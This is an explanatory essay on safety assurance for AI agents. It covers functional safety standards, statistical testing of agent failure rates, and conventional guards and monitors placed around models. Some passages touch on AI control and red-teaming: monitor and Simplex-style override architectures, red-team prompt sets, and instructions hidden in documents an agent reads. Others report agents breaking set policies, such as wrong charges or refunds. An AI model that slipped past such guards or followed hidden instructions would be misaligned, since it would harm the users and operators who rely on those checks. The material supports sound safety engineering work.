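In 2024, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions. The report classifies AI by technology and by use. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

The technology classes are the three in the draft of IEC 61508, from class I, for which existing methods are enough, to class III, for which none are adequate. Parts of one component may belong to different classes. The program library that runs a neural network can be class I, while the network itself is more likely to be class II or III. The usage level describes the AI's role:

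| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but unable to make decisions automatically, as in some diagnostics |
| B1 | Used only during development, for a function that can make decisions automatically |
| B2 | Used only during development, for a function that cannot |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
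| D | Outside the safety function and sufficiently separated that it cannot affect it |

Engineers then combine the class with the usage level. For class I, they apply existing standards at every usage level. For class II at levels A1 to C, they add requirements suited to the use. For class III at those levels, the report offers no suitable set of requirements. At level D, existing standards are enough for every class, because the separation protects the safety function. Level D is also the only level at which the AI may keep learning during operation.

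In a chemical plant, an agent that could trigger an emergency shutdown would be at level A1. If its language model belonged to class III, engineers would have no recognised way to justify using it. An agent that adjusts production, and so changes how often the plant needs a shutdown, would be at level C. One that writes shift reports on an isolated computer would be at level D. These levels are not SILs, which engineers still derive from the plant's hazards.

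Safety engineers already use language-model agents as development aids. ELISA's *Applying AI to safety critical product development* (2026), a set of slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, puts an agent that checks software requirements in a lower-risk usage class because its effect on safety is indirect. The slides then cover the ways its output could be wrong. If it overlooks an error in the requirements, for example, engineers may discover the defect late, so the project restricts the agent's workflow and relies on later development steps to catch what it misses. The slides' general policy is that the project should not deploy AI whose risk it cannot classify.

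TR 5469 gives guidance, while its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, will contain requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for Part 1 from the German standards institute DIN, developers should use these requirements together with the functional safety standards that already apply. BSI, the British standards body, describes the series as applicable to all types of AI unless it specifies otherwise, with particular detail on machine learning. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains the examples of application, was still a committee draft when the comment period closed in April 2026.

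*Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Diemert et al., 2023) proposes including the difficulty of the AI's task in the grade. Engineers first determine the SIL from the risk, as usual. They then rate how varied the inputs are (input entropy) and how loosely the inputs determine the outputs (output non-determinism). The SIL and these ratings together give an "AI-SIL", which determines the development and verification techniques. A network that reads a dial from a fixed camera would rate low on both, while an agent that reads free text and plans its own actions would rate high and need more work, even if its failure could do no more harm. The paper illustrates the method with examples from cars, aviation and medicine, but examples cannot show that the additional work makes failures rarer.

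The car industry has been more reluctant to prescribe techniques. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles (ISO, 2024), includes a section on applying ISO 26262 to AI. It does not set detailed requirements because nobody can specify which features of the process or the product would make the remaining risk acceptably low, according to a passage quoted in slides by Critical Systems Labs, a safety consultancy. Instead, it sets out principles that each project uses to build its own assurance argument. This weakens the case for graded rigor, because ISO 26262 can list techniques for ordinary software at ASIL D, while a team with an AI component has to justify its own choice of techniques.

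### Aviation's upper limit

The aviation industry is writing a counterpart to DO-178C for machine learning. SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) argues that one is necessary because training produces the detailed design, which people cannot readily understand or trace to the system's purpose.

Under the draft, a safety assessment of the whole system still assigns the level. Engineers then treat the model and the data processing it needs to run as a single unit. They write requirements for its performance, its data and the development process, and the level determines which objectives they must meet and what evidence they must produce. They may not use the guideline if the assigned level is above C. This cap, which the drafters describe as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology, excludes the functions whose failure is most likely to kill people.

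The first issue also covers only models that learn from examples with known answers (supervised learning) and stay fixed once in service. Developers usually train the language models in agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and receives rewards, so they would fall outside it. The first issue was due in June 2026, after the drafters had worked through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists a target of 31 December 2026 for the first issue and mid-2027 for a report on reinforcement learning.

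Meanwhile, EASA is preparing regulations, and in November 2025 it proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. The specifications consider both the AI's authority and, as for conventional systems, its effect on safety. Authority ranges from Level 0, where AI processes information without any link to decisions, to Level 3, where it may operate with little or no human intervention. In *Navigating the Runway*, a Halldale trade article, EASA explains that it will at first limit how critical an AI system may be and will not allow safety-related systems to learn during operation. Operators would introduce new versions of a model through a controlled and documented process.

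The rules are unfinished. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the comment period ended in March 2026 and that EASA had yet to respond by September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) has also released a draft concept paper that extends its technical guidance to reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems. Both efforts reflect the view that assurance of machine learning should rise with the possible harm, but the industry draft offers no method for the most severe harm.

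### A runway system at design assurance level A

In a study for the FAA, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) went beyond this limit with a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of the runway after touchdown. Three cameras each feed a neural network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its nose and that line. The flight management system compares the three results and sends steering commands to the autopilot. Because a steering failure could be catastrophic, the team assumed the system would be DAL A.

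For the networks, they did not follow DO-178C's list of objectives. They argued for three "overarching properties", which NASA and the FAA are considering as an alternative basis for approving unconventional software:

- *Intent*: the requirements correctly and completely capture what people want from the system.
- *Correctness*: the system meets those requirements under foreseeable operating conditions.
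- *Innocuity*: any part of the system that the requirements do not call for has no unacceptable effect.

A developer must support the premises of each argument with evidence. The level still matters because the developer needs a plan suited to it, which specifies how independent the checks must be. The team also requires developers to use separate data for developing the network and for qualifying it, so that they cannot fit it to the final test.

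Innocuity was the most difficult property. In ordinary code, a reviewer can look for lines that don't trace to a requirement, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts and trace each one this way. Paul and colleagues therefore listed ways in which the network could contribute to an accident and required a countermeasure for each. Distorted images might cause wrong answers, so the training data must include all known variations of that kind. The network might also give a wrong answer for a normal image unlike those it was trained on. No requirement on the network can rule this out, so they required the flight management system to announce a failure if all three networks disagree for ten cycles in a row.

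The evidence about the network was modest. The team used a public model that other researchers had trained on 179,327 simulated images, all from a camera on the right wing of one type of aircraft at one airport. The images were only 8 by 16 pixels after processing. On 26,396 test images, the model's average squared error was four to six times as large at night as in the morning, in the afternoon or under cloud. The team conducted no flights and did not gather the evidence that its premises require. The study shows how an argument for a DAL A network might look, but not that any network deserves that level.

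Several of the missing pieces are hard research problems. Paul and colleagues list how to define an abnormal image, estimate a network's failure probability, test whether a dataset is representative, and detect failures during operation. They concede that it is hard to prove that every way a network can fail has been found, though the innocuity argument depends on finding them all. Their alarm could also miss a mistake that two networks share, because the networks would still agree, and networks with the same training could easily make the same mistake. They offered redundancy only as a simple example of a countermeasure.

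An agent would be harder still. The runway network produces two numbers that a tester can compare with the aircraft's true position, whereas an agent produces text and sequences of actions, and many different ones may be acceptable.

### Other things called levels

AI policy uses "level" in at least two senses that have little to do with the integrity a function needs. One is the confidence an audit gives. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for outside audits of companies that develop the most capable models. At AAL-1, described in the paper as the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential information and examine risks across the whole company. At AAL-4, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. The paper recommends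 AAL-1 as a starting point for these companies and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced, and describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible.

The other is a capability threshold. Several AI laboratories have safety policies that require stronger safeguards for a model that can do certain dangerous things, such as substantially help someone make a biological weapon. The threshold applies to the model, whatever job a customer gives it.

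One product can rank high on one scale and low on another. The agent that gives a hospital's opening hours might use a model that has crossed a laboratory's highest threshold, yet need little testing because it can only read a public page. An audit at AAL-4 might establish with great confidence that a developer had done almost no testing. Familiar terms can also mislead, as *AI-DAL* (Cox, 2024) uses the aviation term for a proposal about the security of AI systems.

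### An illustration with four tiers

The following tiers illustrate how rigor could be graded for an agent. They are not part of any standard, and their numbers are matters of judgement. Each tier includes the requirements of the tiers to its left, except those it replaces. A guard is conventional software that checks an agent's proposed action and can block it.

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
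|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst credible harm | Inconvenience | Loss or delay that staff can put right | Serious harm that nobody can undo | Death |
| Hospital example | Gives opening hours | Books appointments | Sends records to other clinics | Changes medication doses |
| Prompt | Version control; author checks each change | A colleague reviews each change | Links from each instruction to a written requirement and back; approval from outside the team | Approval from outside the department; safety engineers review instructions without a requirement |
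| Tool permissions | Reads public information only | Reversible changes, with limits in the tool's code | Irreversible actions only for approved recipients or purposes | A guard or a person approves each hazardous action |
| Tool verification | Basic tests | Tests against written requirements | Independent code review; decision coverage | MC/DC |
| Number of test tasks | 50 | 500 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
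| Test coverage | Each main task | Each instruction and each tool | Tool errors, forbidden requests and conflicting instructions | Each condition in a hazardous rule, changed by itself |
| Who writes the tests | Developer | Developer, with a colleague's review | Someone else, who hides them from the prompt's author | A separate organisation |
| Model change | Rerun the tests | Keep the model version fixed; rerun all tests before switching | Add new tasks; independent approval | Treat as a new agent and repeat the hazard analysis |

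Most rows adapt an existing practice, but several depend on something that DO-178C and IEC 61508 do not supply:

| Row | Practice behind it | What has no counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | DO-178C version control, traceability and independent review | Instructions that the system may fail to follow |
| Tool permissions | Separate protective functions in IEC 61508 | Graded permissions for software that chooses its own actions |
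| Tool verification | DO-178C reviews and structural coverage | Nothing, since tools are conventional software |
| Number of test tasks | IEC 61508's optional annex on software with a history of use | A number in DO-178C, which sets none |
| Test coverage | DO-178C tests derived from requirements | Structural coverage of the model |
| Who writes the tests | Independence in DO-178C and IEC 61508 | An agreed rule on whether a second language model counts as someone else |
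| Model change | IEC 61508 revalidation after a change | A way to find which behaviours a new model affects |

The prompt row transfers least well. A computer will execute the line of code a reviewer approved, but a model may fail to follow an approved instruction or follow it in a way nobody intended. DO-178C also has different objectives for requirements, design and code, and it is unclear which of these a prompt is.

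Tools are the easiest part to assure, because developers can apply the existing standards directly to the tools' code. The permissions for Tier 4 need more care. A person who has approved hundreds of correct dose changes may stop reading new ones, and EASA warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The tiers also don't cover attacks in which an outsider hides instructions in a document that the agent will read, and the first issue of ARP6983 leaves out information security too.

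If an agent completes 500 tasks without a hazardous action, and those tasks are a fair sample of real use, the arithmetic behind the IEC 61508 annex gives 99% confidence that hazardous actions will occur in fewer than 1 in 100 tasks. With 50,000 such tasks, the limit falls to 1 in 10,000. That limit is still too high for Tier 4, because an agent that changed 1,000 doses a day at that rate would make a hazardous change about every ten days. Tier 4 therefore requires a guard or a person as well as testing.

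The coverage required at Tier 4 is patterned on MC/DC. Suppose the rule is that the agent may raise a dose only if a doctor has ordered the change and a pharmacist has confirmed it. One test meets both conditions, and two others each omit one. In conventional code, these three tests would exercise the whole decision. A model contains no such decision to inspect, and it may respond differently if the same order is reworded, so passing the tests shows only that the agent followed the rule in those three cases.

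Model changes justify stricter treatment than IEC 61508 gives to ordinary modifications. The standard's 1997 draft highly recommends complete revalidation after a modification only at SIL 3 and above. A programmer who changes one function can usually work out which others depend on it, but any behaviour may change when a supplier replaces a language model. Even Tier 1 therefore requires the developer to rerun the tests after a model change. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar rule for audits, in which each finding comes with a list of its assumptions and lapses automatically when one of them no longer holds.

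## The case for measuring agent failure rates instead

Standards bodies settled on grades of development effort because nobody could measure how rarely critical software failed. Butler and Finelli's flight control program would have needed 114 years of testing on 10,000 machines to produce one failure. Many AI agents are easier to test because they receive separate requests, and a developer can copy their tools and data into a simulation, run thousands of requests in parallel and count the failures. If developers can now measure the failure rate, they could base the safety claim on it.

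A measured failure rate describes the finished agent, whatever goes on inside the model, and does not rely on the unproven link between careful work and rare failures. Engineers can also compare it with the failure rates of other parts. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) gives the example of a system that fails if a mechanical part fails, which has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. Engineers who assume that the program almost never fails will try to improve the mechanical part. But if the program and its backup each have an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. The engineers are then working on the wrong component, because the mechanical part is ten times less likely to cause a failure.

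Ashmore, who worked at a British defence laboratory, used an automated setup to test a control algorithm at 320 cases a second on one processor core. At that speed, it takes about four hours to run the 4.61 million tests that support a failure probability of one in a million with 99% confidence. Agents are much slower, but many have less demanding failure-rate targets.

### How many clean runs are enough

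Suppose an agent fails on each run with probability p, and the runs are independent. The probability that n runs in a row all succeed is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a failure rate of p or worse with 95% confidence, a tester chooses n so that an agent that bad would pass the whole test at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For small p this is close to 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. The results can be set beside the SIL bands for functions that act on demand:

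| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free runs needed | SIL band just below that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | SIL 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | SIL 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | SIL 3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | SIL 4 |

These figures are the least demanding that fit each band. Those in the annex to IEC 61508 are much higher because it uses 99% confidence and the strict end of the band. A simulation also leaves out the sensors and valves that a SIL covers.

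If a run takes a minute and costs ten cents, the test in the last row of the table costs about $3,000, and 1,000 copies of the agent running in parallel finish it in half an hour. Allowing one failure raises the number of runs needed to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 2,995 to about 4,740. If the developer changes the prompt to fix the failure, the count restarts, as it does for any repaired program.

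Existing test suites are often too small for such claims. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the formula to eight public sets of prompts that testers use to provoke harmful output. Seven are large enough to rule out a rate of 1 in 100, but none can rule out 1 in 1,000. A model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts has a 73% chance of a perfect score on one set of 313 prompts. A perfect score on the largest set, which has 2,100 prompts, rules out only rates above about 1 in 700.

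Informal rules for trusting agents can be weaker still. Under one such rule, a person reviews each of an agent's actions until ten in a row are acceptable, after which the agent works alone. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) calculates that ten clean approvals are consistent with a failure rate as high as 25.9%. If the reviewer rejects bad actions and the count then restarts, a qualifying run contains only actions the reviewer let through. The record may therefore reflect the reviewer's skill more than the agent's, and no one will be reviewing the actions once the agent works alone.

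### Targets per hour

The chance of a failure grows quickly when an agent is in constant use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the probability that a model completes its next n tasks without a failure, under a given operational profile. With a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 tasks, an agent has about a 90% chance of completing 1,000 tasks without a failure, and a busy agent may receive that many in an hour.

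For systems in continuous use, IEC 61508 sets its targets in dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 1 allows at most one in 100,000 hours. For an agent handling 1,000 requests an hour, that is one dangerous failure in 100 million requests. Ruling out a higher rate takes about 300 million failure-free runs, which would cost $30 million at ten cents each. If each run took about a minute, 1,000 copies of the agent would need seven months to finish them. SIL 4 would require at least 300 billion runs.

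Butler and Finelli worked out how the testing time depends on how often a system receives inputs. If each input fails with probability p, a tester needs 1/p inputs on average to see a failure. In their model, p is approximately P/(Kt), where P is the acceptable probability of failure during a mission of t hours and K is the number of inputs per hour. If one test takes time R, the expected testing time is

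D = RKt / P

Fewer inputs in real use therefore mean less testing. For a failure probability of one in a billion over ten hours, with each test taking a tenth of a second, they obtained:

| Inputs in real use | Expected time to the first failure in testing |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a second | 114,000 years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 a day | 1.32 years |
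| 1 a month | 16 days |

The last row is an exception to the paper's conclusion, since testers can measure even an extremely low failure rate if the system acts rarely and they can test it quickly. Butler and Finelli played down this exception. They pointed out that testers cannot change how often a flight control program receives inputs, that slower systems usually do more work on each input, and that checking the answers also takes time.

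An agent that decides once a month whether to shut down a plant might fit the exception. If each test takes a minute instead of a tenth of a second, testing takes 26 years instead of 16 days, but running 1,000 copies in parallel cuts that to about ten days. A zero-failure test at 95% confidence takes three times as long.

Developers of a busy agent may also be able to use the exception, because they can control how often the agent could do harm. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 requests an hour, but the software around it makes the dangerous tool available for only one of them. The target of one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours then becomes one in 100,000 requests where the tool is available, and about 300,000 runs are enough. The claim then also depends on the software that restricts the tool.

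### Combining tests with prior confidence

The 95% in the zero-failure test means that an agent whose failure rate is above the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing. Most people would prefer to know the probability that the agent is good enough. Bayesian inference can provide this, but it requires a prior, which specifies how likely the assessor thought each possible failure rate was before testing. Few assessors can give a full prior, and some may be able to say only that they are 80% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, as in the example from *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019).

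Conservative Bayesian inference makes do with such a partial statement. Of all the priors that agree with it, the method uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, show how this works for an expert who believes, with doubt x, that a system's failure probability is at most y. Before any testing, the worst case is that the probability is exactly y if the expert is right and 1 if the expert is wrong. The probability that the next demand fails is then

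x + y − xy

This is harsh because an expert who is 99% confident that the failure probability is no worse than 1 in 2,000 can claim no better than about 1 in 95. The 1% of doubt accounts for almost all of that figure.

A few successful demands change the result considerably, since a system that always fails could not have produced them. The worst case is now that the doubtful part of the prior sits at some smaller failure probability z, high enough to matter but low enough to have escaped notice. After n successes, the probability that the next demand fails is at most

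[(1 − x) y (1 − y)^n + x z (1 − z)^n] / [(1 − x)(1 − y)^n + x (1 − z)^n]

with z chosen to make the result as large as possible. After only 50 successes, the same expert can claim about 1 in 1,750. Most of the strength of that claim comes from the expert's initial confidence, because 50 clean runs by themselves rule out only failure rates above about 6%. A more sceptical assessor, who is 50% confident that the rate is no worse than 1 in 1,000, reaches about 1 in 780 after 1,000 clean runs.

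No amount of testing can make the claim better than y unless an expert is willing to give some probability to the system having no faults at all. Bishop and colleagues think this can be reasonable for a very simple program whose developers have formally verified parts of it, but it would be hard to defend for a language model. The method also doesn't establish where the initial confidence in an agent should come from. It could come from records of careful development, so measurement may not entirely replace graded rigor.

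Researchers have developed the method mainly for self-driving cars. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that it could make the amount of road testing needed feasible if confidence is already fairly high. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version for staged deployment, in which operators limit exposure at first and increase it as the record of safe operation grows. Other versions reuse some evidence from before a software change, which would help with agents whose models change every few months.

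*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies a related method directly to language-model agents. It estimates the failure probability separately for each kind of request and repeats the calculation with many priors. The spread of the estimates shows how much they depend on the prior, but does not include the uncertainty from the limited number of tests.

### Success on every attempt

Agent developers usually report pass@1, the share of tasks that an agent completes on a single attempt. A stricter measure, pass^k, is the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. For a single task with success probability ρ, this probability is ρ^k. If c of N attempts at a task succeed, testers can estimate ρ^k without bias by dividing the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c successes by the number of ways to choose k from all N.

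Pass@1 and pass^8 together show how failures are distributed across tasks. Suppose two agents each have a pass@1 of 50%. One always completes the same half of the tasks and never completes the others, so its pass^8 is also 50%. The other has a 50% chance of success on each attempt at any task, so its pass^8 is 0.4%. The first agent is much easier to use safely, because its developer can find the tasks it fails and give them to someone else.

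The measure became known through τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on one attempt but had a pass^8 of 25%, according to *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026). More recent models still show a gap. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks with set policies, in settings such as retail, insurance and banking, and checked the final state of the simulated records. Claude Opus 5 completed 66.5% of the tasks on one attempt and had a pass^20 of 47.5%. The same two figures for the open-weight model Kimi-K3 were 57.4% and 17.6%.

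Opus 5's result is better than it may look, because it was highly consistent on about half of the tasks. If it had failed at random with the same probability on every task, its pass^20 would have been about 0.03%. But 20 attempts are too few to support a safety claim about any one task. An agent that completes a task 20 times out of 20 could still fail on it up to 14% of the time, at 95% confidence.

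### What researchers now measure

The broadest study so far comes from a group at Princeton University. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed four dimensions of reliability from safety engineering and defined 12 measures for them:

- *Consistency* is whether repeated runs give the same result by similar steps and at similar cost.
- *Robustness* is whether the agent copes with tool errors, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
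- *Predictability* is whether its stated confidence matches its success.
- *Safety* is how often it breaks set rules and how serious the consequences are.

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 research and file-handling tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, five times each. They also rewrote each instruction in five ways and made tools fail with 20% probability.

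Reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, although the models became considerably more accurate. Gains were moderate on the airline tasks and almost zero on GAIA. Most models handled failing tools well, but many did worse when the same instruction was reworded. Recent models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

These scores are not failure rates. The team calculated outcome consistency by averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeeded on a task. A task that an agent fails every time therefore scores a perfect 1, while one it completes three times out of five scores 0.04. The researchers also left safety out of the overall score because an average could hide rare but severe failures.

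Khanal and colleagues show that one rate may not describe an agent well even on a single kind of work. They ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, for 23,392 runs in total. On software tasks, the average score, which gives partial credit, was 0.90 for tasks that take a person up to five minutes and 0.44 for those that take two hours or more. On document processing, the score hardly changed with task length.

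With nearly 30,000 clean runs needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a test of that size looks within reach of a small university team. But repeating a task is not the same as trying a new one. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. For M tasks with N runs each, the variance of the measured success rate is

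τ²/M + q/(MN)

where τ² is how much the true success probability varies between tasks and q is the average variance of a single run on a given task. More runs per task reduce only the second term. In their simulated example of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, the success rate was 48% with a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points, about a third of the correct figure. The zero-failure table therefore calls for thousands of different tasks that represent real use, and for runs that are independent, which is not a safe assumption for agents.

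*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for banks and other financial firms to turn measurements into a formal claim. Each deployed agent would have a profile specifying how independently it acts, in what setting, which actions it may take and what controls contain it. Testers would set pass-or-fail "floors" before testing, and failing a safety floor would block the profile however good the agent's average performance was. A change to the model or its tools could invalidate the profile. In one example, a coding agent must not attempt any catastrophic action during the tests. Passing that floor is much stronger evidence of safety after 30,000 runs than after 30, but Hsu and colleagues leave the number of repetitions as a question for research.

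### The distance from the SIL bands

Claude Opus 5 failed 33.5% of its attempts in the tests by Li and colleagues. SIL 1, the lowest level, allows a failure probability of up to 10%, so the agent would have to fail less than a third as often to qualify. To reach SIL 4, it would have to fail over 3,000 times less often. Milletarì and Kundu report similar rates for Qwen-3.8-27b, a smaller open-weight model. Even after additional training on this kind of work, it failed 32% to 46% of its attempts, depending on the type of business.

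The comparison is unfair to agents in two ways. Benchmark designers choose difficult tasks, so the same agent would probably fail less often on routine ones. SIL targets cover only dangerous failures, whereas an agent fails a benchmark task if it wrongly refuses a refund or leaves a form unfinished. Its rate of dangerous failures may therefore be far lower than its benchmark failure rate.

None of these studies ran enough tests to establish that lower rate. If an agent had broken no rules in the 26 airline tasks that Rabanser and colleagues used, that would have ruled out only rates above about 11% for such tasks. Counting all 130 runs as independent would lower the limit to 2.3%, which is still in the SIL 1 band.

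Larger tests would also need more accurate scoring. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks and relied on a language model to judge safety violations. They left out the other 24 tasks because other researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answers in the key. A test can measure a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 only if its scoring is wrong much less often than that. If the scoring misses one hazardous action in ten, the true rate is about 11% higher than the measured one. If it misses a whole class of hazardous actions, an agent that takes them can still pass any number of runs.

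## The case for putting the safety claim on conventional software around the model

The tests run so far do not show that any agent's dangerous failures are rare. A developer can avoid this problem by making only a weak safety claim about the model, or none. Engineers then assume that the model may propose any action its tools allow, at any moment. Permissions control which tools and records the agent can reach, limits cap the size and number of its actions, and a guard checks each proposed action against fixed rules before it runs. All three are ordinary code, so developers can build them to SIL 3 or DAL A with methods the standards already prescribe.

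Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, distinguish "safe AI" from "safe use of AI" and favour the second. Engineers can assure traditional software because they know exactly how it works, whereas a language model is a black box. Training suppresses many of the model's harmful outputs but is bound to miss some, because the model has a huge number of individually rare defects. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want something outside the model to check what it does.

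### A simple system beside a complex one

*Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2009) describes two systems at the Sizewell B nuclear power station, either of which can shut down the reactor on its own. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, much of it for testing its own hardware and managing spare components. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was free of faults. The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less and needs no software. Some military aircraft similarly have a basic backup that can only get the pilot home, and some pacemakers have simple hardware to back up their more elaborate programs.

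In a second arrangement, a monitor watches a complex function and can override it. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, in which an advanced controller runs the machine until a monitor detects that the machine is about to leave a safe range. A simpler, verified controller then takes over. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the purpose is to limit the advanced controller's authority without trying to verify that controller. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing language models that advise industrial operators, cites a variant for controllers whose internals are unavailable. Most companies that build on someone else's model also lack access to its internals.

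Existing safety standards already allow a less assured function to rely on an independent, more highly assured monitor. In aviation, a Level C function with a Level A monitor can serve as a Level A system. In automotive safety, ASIL decomposition can assign ASIL D to a monitor and only ordinary quality management to the function it supervises.

A protection system like Sizewell B's suits a plant with a safe state, because it only has to shut the reactor down. An aircraft in flight can't stop, but a monitor can still help if something else can take over, such as the simpler controller in Simplex. Most office agents are closer to the reactor, since the software can refuse a payment and pass the case to a person. A hospital agent that adjusts medication is harder to make safe this way, because blocking a dose may also hurt the patient.

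### The possibly perfect channel

As Knight and Leveson's experiment showed, engineers can't simply multiply the failure probabilities of two programs. Suppose that channel A fails on a fraction pA of demands and channel B on a fraction qB. The probability that both fail on the same demand is

pA × qB + Cov(θA, θB)

where θA and θB measure how likely each channel is to fail on a particular demand, and the covariance is positive if the same demands are hard for both.

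The covariance is rarely known, so Littlewood and Rushby avoid it by considering the probability that channel B has any faults. If B is simple enough, it may have none, in which case it will never fail however long it runs. They call such a channel perfect. Let pB be the probability that B is *not* perfect. One can think of pB as the share of faulty programs among all those that comparable developers might have written for the job.

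If A works or B is perfect, the system is safe. It can fail only when A fails on this demand and B is imperfect, so

P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB

The probability that channel A fails can be multiplied by the probability that channel B contains a fault, because whether B contains a fault is a fixed fact about the program and A's failure on one demand is no evidence about it. A's failure may, however, be a sign that the demand is a hard one, which would make B more likely to fail on it too. The calculation allows for this by making the very pessimistic assumption that if B contains a fault, it fails every time A does.

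In practice an assessor does not know pA or pB and has to estimate them, and the estimates may be linked. If engineers misunderstood what the plant needs, for example, both channels may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby assign a probability C to all such shared faults and assume that the system is certain to fail if one exists. The bound becomes

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

where PA and PB are the assessor's estimates for the two channels when there is no shared fault. Their example uses 1 in 100,000 for C and 1 in 1,000 for each channel:

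0.00001 + 0.99999 × 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

That is about 1 in 91,000, which is within the SIL 4 band, although neither channel alone supports a claim better than 1 in 1,000. Over 90% of the figure comes from C, so making both channels ten times better would improve the result only to about 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby doubt that assessors can justify a much smaller C, and British nuclear guidance recommends 1 in 100,000 as the limit for claims about common-cause faults.

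The estimate for channel A can come from random testing. The estimate for channel B relies mainly on mathematical proof, with the doubt divided among the ways a proof can be misleading. It includes about 1 in 10,000 for an error in the proof tool. Most of the rest covers the possibility that the formal specification is wrong or that the proof does not extend to the code that runs. Channel B still needs testing, and a single failure in the final tests invalidates the claim of perfection. The developers must then replace the whole channel.

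### The same arithmetic for an agent

In an agent, the model and its prompt are channel A and the guard is channel B. Suppose a few hundred tests persuade an assessor that an agent tries to pay an unapproved recipient in at most 1 task in 100. The assessor is also 99.9% confident that the guard, which checks recipients, has no faults, and allows 1 in 100,000 for faults shared by the agent and the guard. The bound on unapproved payments is then about 1 in 50,000 tasks. Testing the agent alone would take about 150,000 failure-free runs to support that figure with 95% confidence.

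The 1 in 50,000 figure is a degree of belief, not the rate of bad payments an operator should expect to see. If the guard is perfect and there is no shared fault, there will be no bad payments. If the guard is faulty, there could be as many as one in every 100 tasks until somebody notices. An operator who relies on a guard therefore still needs to check what the agent has done.

The claim also depends on the guard being able to recognise a dangerous action. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter on the result, notes that the system needs a perfect way of telling whether channel A has failed. For a reactor, that may come down to a few temperatures and pressures. For an agent, it depends on the rule:

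| Rule | What the guard needs | Can a guard enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| A payment may not exceed $200 | The amount in the proposed call | Yes |
| The account must belong to this customer | The customer's verified identity and the account record | Yes |
| Money may go only to approved recipients | The recipient and the approved list | Yes |
| The customer must confirm the exact change | A confirmation recorded outside the model | Yes |
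| A refund must be deserved | What really happened, and judgement | Only conditions such as the purchase date |
| Advice must be sound | Expert knowledge of the case | No |

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined 126 requirements from three benchmarks and found that conventional code could enforce 93 of them, or 74%. Simple checks were enough for 88 of the 93, most often a comparison between the proposed tool call and the records. For example, before an airline agent cancels a ticket, the code confirms that the ticket belongs to the customer.

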